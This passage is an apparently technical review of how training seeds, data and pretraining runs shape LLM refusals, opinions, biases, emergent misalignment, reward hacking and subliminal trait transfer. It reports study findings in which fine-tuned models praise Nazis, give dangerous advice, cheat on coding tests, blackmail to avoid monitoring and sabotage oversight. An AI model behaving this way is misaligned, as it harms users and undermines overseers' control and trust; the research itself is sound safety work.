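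Some test requests appear in several wordings. For these, the researchers subtracted each model's average tendency for each request and for each wording, which left only its response to particular combinations of the two. What remained still correlated at 0.946 between models from the same run. For runs that shared only their pretraining data, the subtraction reduced the correlation from 0.772 to 0.421. Runs therefore differed most in their responses to particular combinations. For example, one run might refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another, while a second run does the reverse. Each run does this reliably, but it is hard to describe as a difference in what the models value.

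The models are more naturally described as having learned roughly the same boundary between what to refuse and what to answer, with small differences in where it falls. If a new run raises the log-odds of refusing by 0.5, the refusal rate rises from 50% to 62% for a request on the boundary, but only from 99% to 99.4% for one that the model almost always refused. Small differences between runs would therefore show up mainly on requests near the boundary, which would help explain why outright reversals were so rare.

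Repeated sampling from finished models shows which requests lie near the boundary between refusing and answering. *The Instability of Safety* tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times per model, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the decision changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, and even at temperature zero it changed for 5% to 12%. Some of these changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals reduced the average share of requests with a change from 24.9% to 11.4%.

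The changes were concentrated in particular subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable, probably because safety training includes clear guidance on self-harm, whereas it is less clear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. These seeds affect only sampling, so the test doesn't show that training runs differ on the same subjects, but requests that a single model answers inconsistently are the obvious ones to test for such differences.

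Limited competence could also explain some of the unevenness, since models this small must often fail to recognize a dangerous request. Some runs are slightly more cautious than others, which may be the closest thing to a difference in values, but the standard deviation of the overall refusal rate is only 2.7 points.

A split over a whole subject, such as one run refusing nearly all copyright requests and another refusing almost none, would be stronger evidence that runs differ in what they treat as harmful. If such splits were common among the 150 models, even over a subject making up only 1% of the requests, outright reversals would have been several times as frequent as the 0.2% that the researchers found.

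## Opinions and biases across fine-tuning runs

In the refusal experiments, replacing the safety examples changed the models' behavior much more than a new pretraining run did. Researchers can make a more controlled comparison with opinions, because they can choose exactly what share of the training examples expresses each view. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied that share and then repeated part of the experiment with different seeds.

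### Training on two groups' answers

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those where two groups' most common answers differed. This left 200 questions for political party (Democrats and Republicans), 156 for education and 104 for religion. For part of each set, they wrote 25 rewordings of every question and paired each rewording with one group's most common answer. They made eleven versions of this training data, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

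Three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights were then trained on each version. There were five training paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. One path ended there, and the others continued with direct preference optimization (DPO), reinforcement learning, or both in either order.

The agreement score measures which group a trained model sides with:

$$A = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's majority answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer to 60 questions, the Republican answer to 20 and some other answer to 10 has a score of 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the model gives the two groups' answers equally often.

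After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 0.00 and 0.99 on questions that the training data covered, depending on the data mixture. The scores were more lopsided than the data. A mixture with 60% Democratic examples gave a score of 0.72, and one with 40% gave 0.26.

Liu and colleagues trained the party models with three seeds to measure the effect of chance. The seed changed the order of the data, the answers sampled in reinforcement learning, and the starting values of the LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the model and were the only weights trained. The table gives the standard deviation of the agreement score between seeds, averaged over the eleven mixtures as a root mean square.

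| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Then reinforcement learning, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

Even the largest of these figures is less than a tenth of the swing the data produced. Some of the spread probably comes from independent errors on individual questions. If the training data covered about half of the 200 party questions, these errors could produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.03, and about half of the entries are no larger than that.

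One might expect seeds to matter most when the data are evenly balanced, because nothing in the examples then favors either group. The published figures allow a rough check. For Llama on the last path, the spread was 0.056 over all eleven mixtures but only 0.020 over the eight unequal mixtures that contained both views. The variances at 0%, 50% and 100% must therefore add up to

$$11 \times 0.056^2 - 8 \times 0.020^2 \approx 0.031$$

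Assuming the two one-sided mixtures hardly varied, the balanced one had a standard deviation of about 0.18, enough for one seed to lean clearly Democratic and another clearly Republican. But the same calculation gives no consistent result for the other fourteen combinations, and in about half of them the balanced mixture seems to have varied less than the unequal ones.

The models also shifted toward the majority view on survey questions that the training data did not cover, but this shift was smaller and leveled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. Seeds might well matter more on these questions, but the figures from three seeds cover only the questions in the training data.

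In some cases, the order of the training stages had a larger effect than the seed. Models exaggerated the imbalance least when reinforcement learning came after DPO, and much more when it came before. Order also affected how easily later training could undo a preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every Llama model back to 0.5, whereas DPO on balanced data left most of the original preference in place. When training included reinforcement learning, some models did not return to 0.5 with any mixture.

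Two models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily their opinions change. Liu and colleagues instructed Llama models trained in two stages to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage switched on 14% of questions, compared with 39% for models that were neutral after the first stage and leaned Democratic only after the second. Similar scores across seeds therefore don't prove that the models' opinions are equally stable.

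### Biases that instruction data hardly address

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment and are rarely mentioned in fine-tuning data. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To measure it, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, once directly and once after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

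The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on general instruction data with three seeds each. Some biases were stable across seeds, but others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, did. Bias scores averaged over the seeds partly matched those of the versions fine-tuned by the models' developers (correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

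They then swapped the instruction datasets, so that each base model trained on the data normally used for the other. If the instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar biases, but if the base model mattered more, the biases should persist after the swap. The researchers grouped the models by base model and by instruction data, then compared the groupings using the silhouette score, which is near 0 when models are no closer to others in their group than to models outside it, and 1 when the groups are perfectly separate. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014.

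The base model therefore mattered more, and the researchers found the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. However, the groups were far from distinct, since two models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer than two with different bases.

Itzhak and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, but OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. The experiment used only one pretraining run of each model, so it can't show whether a second OLMo, pretrained on the same text with a new seed, would have the same biases. The refusal experiments separated the effect of the pretraining run from that of the pretraining data, and the run accounted for more of the refusal pattern.

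*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, keep their base model's leaning toward agency or communion, two broad dimensions of moral value. With enough preference data, though, the differences between reward models built on different base models narrowed.

In the opinion experiment, by contrast, the fine-tuning data determined almost everything, perhaps because they contained the answers to the test questions many times over. General instruction data contain little about whether an irrelevant number should affect a budget. This suggests that a trait comes out much the same in every run if the fine-tuning examples state it directly, and depends more on the base model and on chance if they don't.

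### When the effect is as small as the noise

A study of writing style fits this pattern quite well. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on 519 short, plainly written Korean answers to change its style. The style changed as intended with all three seeds, and the median answer length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152, 74 and 118.

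Han also measured stereotyping, which the training did not target. The test had 8,139 questions about social groups. None gave enough information for an answer, so the right response was always "unknown". The share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with the three seeds. Only the first increase was clearly different from zero after Han accounted for many questions sharing templates. The gap between the highest and lowest seeds, 0.68 points, was larger than the smallest increase.

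When the model was instead trained on longer answers to the same prompts, in the original style, stereotyped answers fell by 1.17, 1.30 and 1.28 points. The training text seems to have determined whether stereotyped answers rose or fell, while the size of the rise depended partly on the seed.

The rise came mostly from the model answering more often. If $A$ is the share of these questions that the model answers at all and $L$ the share of its answers that are stereotyped, the overall share of stereotyped answers is $S = A \times L$. The change from the original model (subscript 0) to the trained one (subscript 1) splits exactly into two parts:

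$$\Delta S = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

With the first seed, 1.15 of the 1.24 points came from the first part. That part reflects the model becoming more likely to commit to an answer, not a stronger preference for stereotypes. Han cautions that the second part doesn't cleanly measure any underlying preference, because the trained model was answering a different set of questions.

In another version, the training answers were short but kept their hedges and clarifying questions. The share of questions answered changed by −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points across the three seeds. A researcher who trained only one seed could have concluded that this style makes a model answer more questions or fewer, depending on the seed. Han could not identify the cause. The brevity and the hedging may have had opposing effects, much as mixed sentence types produced unstable runs in the experiments on forming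 questions.

Accuracy in the Greek fine-tuning study fits the pattern less well. Before fine-tuning, the model did not reason in Greek on any of 1,000 questions. Afterward it reasoned in Greek with all three seeds, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The training examples demonstrated both reasoning in Greek and reasoning correctly, but only the use of Greek was stable across seeds. Copying a language is probably much easier than learning to solve logic problems, where the second seed did worst.

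The Greek result also exaggerates the contrast because every seed reached the maximum score, leaving little room for variation. Reasoning length is a fairer comparison, and it varied only moderately, from 132 to 152 words.

In one set-up, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that the model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model began answering "unknown" instead. The researchers interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer, not a loss of ability. In the Korean study, too, the seed mostly affected how readily the model committed to an answer, and in the refusal experiments the order of the post-training examples mainly affected overall caution. A model's general threshold for answering may be among the properties that chance changes most easily in fine-tuning.

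Three seeds can reveal that a result is unstable, but they measure the instability very poorly. The standard deviation of the three Greek accuracies is 4.4 points, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two set-ups when the standard deviation is $\sigma$, each needs approximately

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

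runs. With $\sigma = 4.4$, that is about 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 for one of 3.2 points.

Agreement among a few seeds on the direction of a change is also weak evidence. If each seed were equally likely to raise or lower a score, three seeds would all agree a quarter of the time. Han compared three style runs with three runs on the original answers. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the usual permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.10, even though the groups did not overlap. The evidence for a real difference is its size, which was about seven times the standard deviation within each group.

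The figures from Liu and colleagues are less fragile, because each combines results from eleven mixtures. But they come from only three seeds, and the runs at different mixtures are not fully independent. On the longer paths, all eleven final models for a given seed start from the same earlier checkpoint.

### Shared preferences across developers

Models from different developers differ in data, architecture and code as well as in seed, yet they often have similar preferences. *Utility Engineering* compared the preferences of 23 models over 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Pairs of more capable models assigned more similar values to the outcomes. Most of the models tested also had similar preferences over 150 policy proposals for the United States.

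Part of the trend with capability may come from measurement noise. The less capable models chose less consistently, and this noise lowers the measured similarity, as it did in the refusal experiments. If noise made up half the variance in each model's estimates, two models with identical underlying preferences would have a measured similarity of only about 0.5. Correcting for the noise would show how much of the trend remains.

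*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models gave similar responses to open-ended writing requests. The study gave 100 such requests to 25 models. On a standard numerical measure of similarity in meaning, the average between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of responses that expressed clearly different ideas in answer to the same request scored above 0.8, the main threshold for calling responses similar. Ordinary pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so this baseline explains only part of the effect. In Schaeffer and colleagues'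 sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses used the river metaphor. Neither study compared the models with people.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words and counted exact matches. When 105 models were asked to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". When asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data from people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

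These answers are a useful test of the pattern suggested above, even though a favorite tree is not a value. Fine-tuning data rarely specify which tree to name, so the pattern alone would predict disagreement. Something else the models share must determine their choice.

The evidence points mainly to pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 general examples, including 30 that showed the format of a metaphor but did not involve time or the other four test topics. For four of the five topics, the model still had a clear favorite comparison, which must have come from pretraining. When they added one example calling time a sandwich, the model's most common choice was still a river. The sandwich comparison took hold only with five to seven copies of the example, whereas a single example was enough to strengthen a comparison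 the model already favored. So a direct statement in the fine-tuning data does not always determine a trait, especially when the statement is rare and conflicts with what the base model learned.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to bring out these shared preferences. In three series of open models with published intermediate checkpoints, Parikh found that this stage moved the answers closest to those of other models. The most popular answer was also the most common word in the language, among the answers given, in only 14 of 96 categories, so the preferences do not simply follow word frequency. Fortier and colleagues also could not predict the favorite metaphors from frequencies in the pretraining text alone.

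Distillation, in which one model trains on another's output, is a second possible cause. Liu and colleagues tested it by training small models on answers from pairs of teacher models with opposing opinions. The questions were about mathematics, general knowledge and language, not opinions. The teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 63 points on covered questions, while their students' scores differed in the same direction by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student. This effect is probably too weak to explain strong similarity by itself. Training on another model's conversations, including its opinions and advice, would presumably transfer much more.

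The shared-data explanation remains a hypothesis for utilities, because nobody has changed the pretraining data and measured the effect on them. Jiang and colleagues also leave open the cause of the similarity. Shared post-training goals, such as being helpful and avoiding offense, could produce some of it without any shared text.

Whatever its cause, this similarity limits how much chance can affect these preferences. Each released model comes from its own training run, so if the seed largely determined the preferences, models from different companies would not agree so often. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because developers test their models before release and can retrain or discard one that behaves oddly.

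Differences between released models are harder to interpret. In Parikh's survey, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda when asked for a cheese and mango when asked for a fruit all eight times, while Claude Sonnet 5, from the same generation, gave answers much closer to the usual ones. The difference is too stable to be sampling noise, but it could come from the training set-up or the seed. Only retraining one of the models could distinguish these causes.

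## Misaligned behavior across repeated training runs

In the opinion experiments, the training examples stated the views that the tests measured. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to misbehave on subjects that the training never covered. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

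*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the broad misbehavior largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not explain it. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers, told Qureshi (2026) that his leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is honest and kind about everything else would be an odd character, and pretraining text contains few like it. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar. Both characters fit the training data, as both rules did in the question task, so the seed might determine which one a run learns.

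The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions used. According to Nadaf, the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. To measure how much the rate varies by chance, researchers therefore need to compare runs on the same questions.

### Two seeds for each of twelve models

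Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds, and then had it complete 240 sentences three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code. A judge model rated the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code model scored than the secure-code model, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant.

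| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not significant | Not significant |

Two models became misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. The effect is probably more consistent than this count suggests, because a small change can move a result across the significance threshold. The first Llama run had a gap of 0.99 points and was not significant, while the second Qwen3-30B-Base run had a gap of 1.00 and was. The five pairs of runs give a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.7 points. The average gaps for these five models range from 0.7 to 3.7 points, so the choice of model mattered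 more than the seed, but a single run of a model with a small average gap could easily have missed the effect.

The second seed gave the larger gap in all five models. If the seeds acted independently in each model, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of the same seed giving the larger gap every time. The seed may have set something that was the same in every model, such as the order of the examples, but five pairs are weak evidence for this.

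Seeds seem to differ partly in when misalignment appears. Training lasted about 40 steps, and Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. In the three models that became misaligned with only one seed, it came at step 28, 32 or 36, near the end of training, so the other seed might also have produced misalignment if training had gone on longer. By the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of what they would learn about writing insecure code, so stopping early prevented most of the misalignment while preserving most of what they learned about the task.

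In open models, even small ones, fine-tuning on bad advice triggers misalignment much more effectively than fine-tuning on insecure code. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. The three resulting models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively.

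### The same persona in separately trained models

If chance decided what kind of misaligned model a run produces, separately trained models should differ internally. Several experiments suggest that they mostly don't.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds for each dataset. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they describe training a sparse autoencoder on the original model and looking for features that became more active after fine-tuning. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The amount its activity increased perfectly separated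 the misaligned models from the aligned ones. They used the same autoencoder for every model, so differences between autoencoder seeds can't explain that separation.

Nadaf found a similar structure in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same text twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Since the text was identical, the difference in the model's activations reflected only what it had been told about the speaker. These differences pointed in much the same directions for four unrelated subjects. Three other tests link this structure to misalignment:

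- Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice shared an internal direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against a baseline of 0.11.
- Removing the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, across three seeds. Removing random directions had no effect.
- Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

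The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it does not isolate the broad effect.

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether their three models also used the same components. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the model toward misalignment, and three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the lists were random, the chance of all three sharing even one head would be less than one in a thousand. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

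Most of these comparisons vary the dataset rather than the seed, which arguably makes them stronger, since a new seed changes less than new data does. But within each experiment, all the models started from the same pretrained weights, and Nadaf's result suggests that those weights already contained the relevant directions. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model from another pretraining run would have a similar latent persona.

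Models that share a direction can still misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

### Looking for a run that stays aligned

A broadly misaligned model may be only one of several solutions that fit the fine-tuning data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach others by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. Some of their schedules raised it again partway through, which can push a network out of one basin and into another. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the data better and was also better aligned. If $\ell$ is a run's loss on the financial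 advice and $s$ its alignment score from 0 to 100, their measure is

$$\max_{\ell_A < \ell_B}\,(s_A - s_B)$$

The largest gap was 16 to 17 points on the 24 questions most often used in this field, but only about 1.5 to 4 points on larger sets of 200 and 320 questions. Sampling noise would shrink by a factor of about 3.7 between 24 and 320 questions. On the harmfulness questions, the gap in harmlessness scores shrank even more, from 15.7 to 2.1. The apparent alternative in the 24-question results was probably an accident of which questions that set contained.

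Zhang and colleagues searched for a well-aligned run but didn't find one. The runs that learned the financial advice best also tended to be the most misaligned. The researchers conclude that the schedules led either to the same solution or to different ones that were all misaligned. They tested one model on one dataset, and changing the schedule is not the same as changing the seed.

### When small changes in the data matter

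The outcome is much less stable when the data change, even in ways that seem irrelevant. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment appeared in the first phase, vanished after only 40 safe examples and did not return in the third phase. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the third phase made the model misaligned again.

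Emergent misalignment is defined by a contrast between models trained on harmful data and models trained on benign data, but this contrast can disappear. When Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, the resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Models trained on the version that gave the insecure code an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, whereas in the original result they were less misaligned than the insecure-code models. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers from an online chemistry forum and found broad misalignment after training on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers, though the downvoted answers caused more.

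Standard questions can also miss misalignment that every run shares, if it appears mainly when prompts resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained models with at least three seeds for each mixture. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt to write its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" normally but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the question mentioned a fishing trip.

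On some questions, training on more insecure code led to less misalignment. This could easily have been noise between runs, so the researchers trained six models instead of three for the mixtures with 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and the pattern remained.

Many other comparisons rest on a single run. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, once for each combination, and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different profiles across these eight kinds. Testing on 3,202 items makes each model's profile fairly precise, but without a second seed it is unclear how much of the profile comes from the dataset and how much from the run.

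For most datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control with the same seed on harmless answers to the same prompts. They argue that differences between a model and its control therefore can't come from training randomness. This seems too strong, because a shared seed can affect the two runs differently and so contribute to the difference between them. For example, the same order of examples could delay misalignment in one run and do nothing in the other. Averaging across the 13 datasets helps with conclusions about a model in general, but not with the profile of any one combination of model and dataset.

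### Runs that learn to cheat

Runs can diverge more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own sampled answers. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this by training Llama-3.3-70B for 24 steps on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. An honest solution would fail, but a program could pass by stopping before the tests ran or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Exploiting such flaws is called reward hacking, and the prompt described how to do it.

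They then measured misalignment in situations unrelated to the coding problems. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for a financial violation. The overall score averages these two tests and eight ratings from simulated conversations.

Misalignment rose at about the same time as cheating began, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. Training almost stops once a model's answers all earn the same reward, so each cheating run went through roughly one burst of updates. This may be why runs that began cheating at different times did not differ more.

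Scores varied even among the runs that cheated. The five ordinary runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny also trained a version of the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable, hoping to keep cheating from leading to wider misalignment. The documents made misalignment worse. Four runs from this version scored between 0.37 and 0.55, with the highest score about 1.5 times the lowest.

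To decide whether the two groups really differ, the right unit is the run, not the test answer. Suppose each of $R$ runs gives $n$ answers. The uncertainty in the group's average is approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{R\,n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs' true rates and $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ is the standard deviation of single answers within a run. More questions shrink only the second term. With four runs, 1,000 answers each and a misalignment rate of 40%, treating all 4,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the runs' true rates have a standard deviation of 7 points, the correct figure is about 3.6 points, and even a million questions would not bring it below 3.5.

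The error bars in the paper's main chart treat each test answer as the unit of analysis, and Jose and Stastny acknowledge that this can understate the variation between runs. In an appendix, they reduce each run to one score and apply a permutation test. Nine runs can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/126, or 0.008, which is what they found. When they left out the blackmail test, on which the documents had raised misalignment even before reinforcement learning, the p-value was 0.016.

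The four reinforcement learning runs seem to have started from a single copy of the model trained on the documents. They show what usually happens to that copy, but another copy, trained on the same documents with a new seed, might have responded differently. More reinforcement learning runs from the same copy would not fix this weakness.

Reward hacking also does not always lead to such broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models deceived and sabotaged oversight more, but gave no misaligned answers on the main test, although the toxic persona feature was more active than before.

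### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Whether a model acquires a trait through subliminal learning can depend on the pretraining run. Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. Experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove anything that could refer to owls, then fine-tune a student model on the numbers. The student becomes more likely to name the owl when asked for its favorite animal. A typical experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), uses 10,000 such samples. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students may also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

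The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and a short calculation shows why. Let both start with weights $\theta_0$, and let a small change $d$ give the teacher its preference. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some unrelated prompt change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. A gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

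$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\mathsf T}J\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If $d$ was itself a gradient step toward loving owls, any movement along $d$ strengthens the student's preference for owls too.

For example, take a network with two weights in which only the first affects the preference, so that $d = (1, 0)$. A prompt with $J = (1, 2)$ moves the student in the direction $(1, 2)$, and one with $J = (1, -2)$ moves it in the direction $(1, -2)$. Together they move it by $(2, 0)$, because the changes to the second weight cancel and the changes to the first add up.

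If the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, its $J$ also differs, and most of the gap between their outputs is unrelated to owls. Imitating the teacher is then not guaranteed to strengthen the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that transfer requires a shared initialization. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports only that the effect is most consistent between models derived from the same model.

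The weaker claim now looks right. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used repeated pretraining runs to test what teacher and student need to share. Students trained on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal, while control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and those students' median gain in the probability of naming it.

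| What teacher and student share | Pythia, 160 million weights | OLMo, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97%, gain of 35.3 points | 86%, gain of 9.6 points |
| Only the initialization | 47%, gain of 6.0 points | 37%, gain of 2.1 points |
| Only the pretraining data | 16%, gain of 1.9 points | 48%, gain of 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, gain of 0.8 points | 37%, gain of 2.5 points |

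All the Pythia models trained on the same text, so "data" refers to the order of the text for Pythia and the choice of text for OLMo. Transfer occurred far more often than chance in every row, but it was much stronger within a single pretrained model. The gains exclude students that failed to beat every control, so they overstate what a typical student learned. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

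"Initialization" can mean the random weights at the start of pretraining or the weights at the start of fine-tuning. The calculation above requires the same weights at the start of fine-tuning. Two pretraining runs that begin with the same random weights but see the data in a different order have different weights by then, which helps explain the second row. In OLMo, sharing only the random starting weights was no better than sharing nothing.

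Tang and colleagues also found that some published Pythia variants, meant to differ only in their random starting weights, had used the same initialization seed, so they had to pretrain replacements. Researchers can catch this simple mistake by checking the first checkpoint.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher used each number. The researchers built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger, instruction-trained models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so transfer in those models probably depends more on the order of the numbers.

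Students no longer gained a consistent advantage from having a teacher based on the same model when they were trained another way, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its full probabilities for every next token. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher's probabilities can include a slightly raised chance of the animal's name even when the name never appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, transfer dropped sharply.

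The pretraining run also affects when a model becomes able to pass on a preference through numbers. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia models, transfer between copies of the same checkpoint stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, but the timing and size of the rise varied between runs. Numbers generated by a model from one run could therefore change another model from that run while barely affecting one from a rerun with a new seed. These experiments mostly concern favorite animals, but Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence from the original work that misalignment can pass between models in the same way. A developer who finds such data harmless to a model from one pretraining run can't assume that they are equally harmless to a model from another.

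## Whether a run's outcome is fixed before it starts

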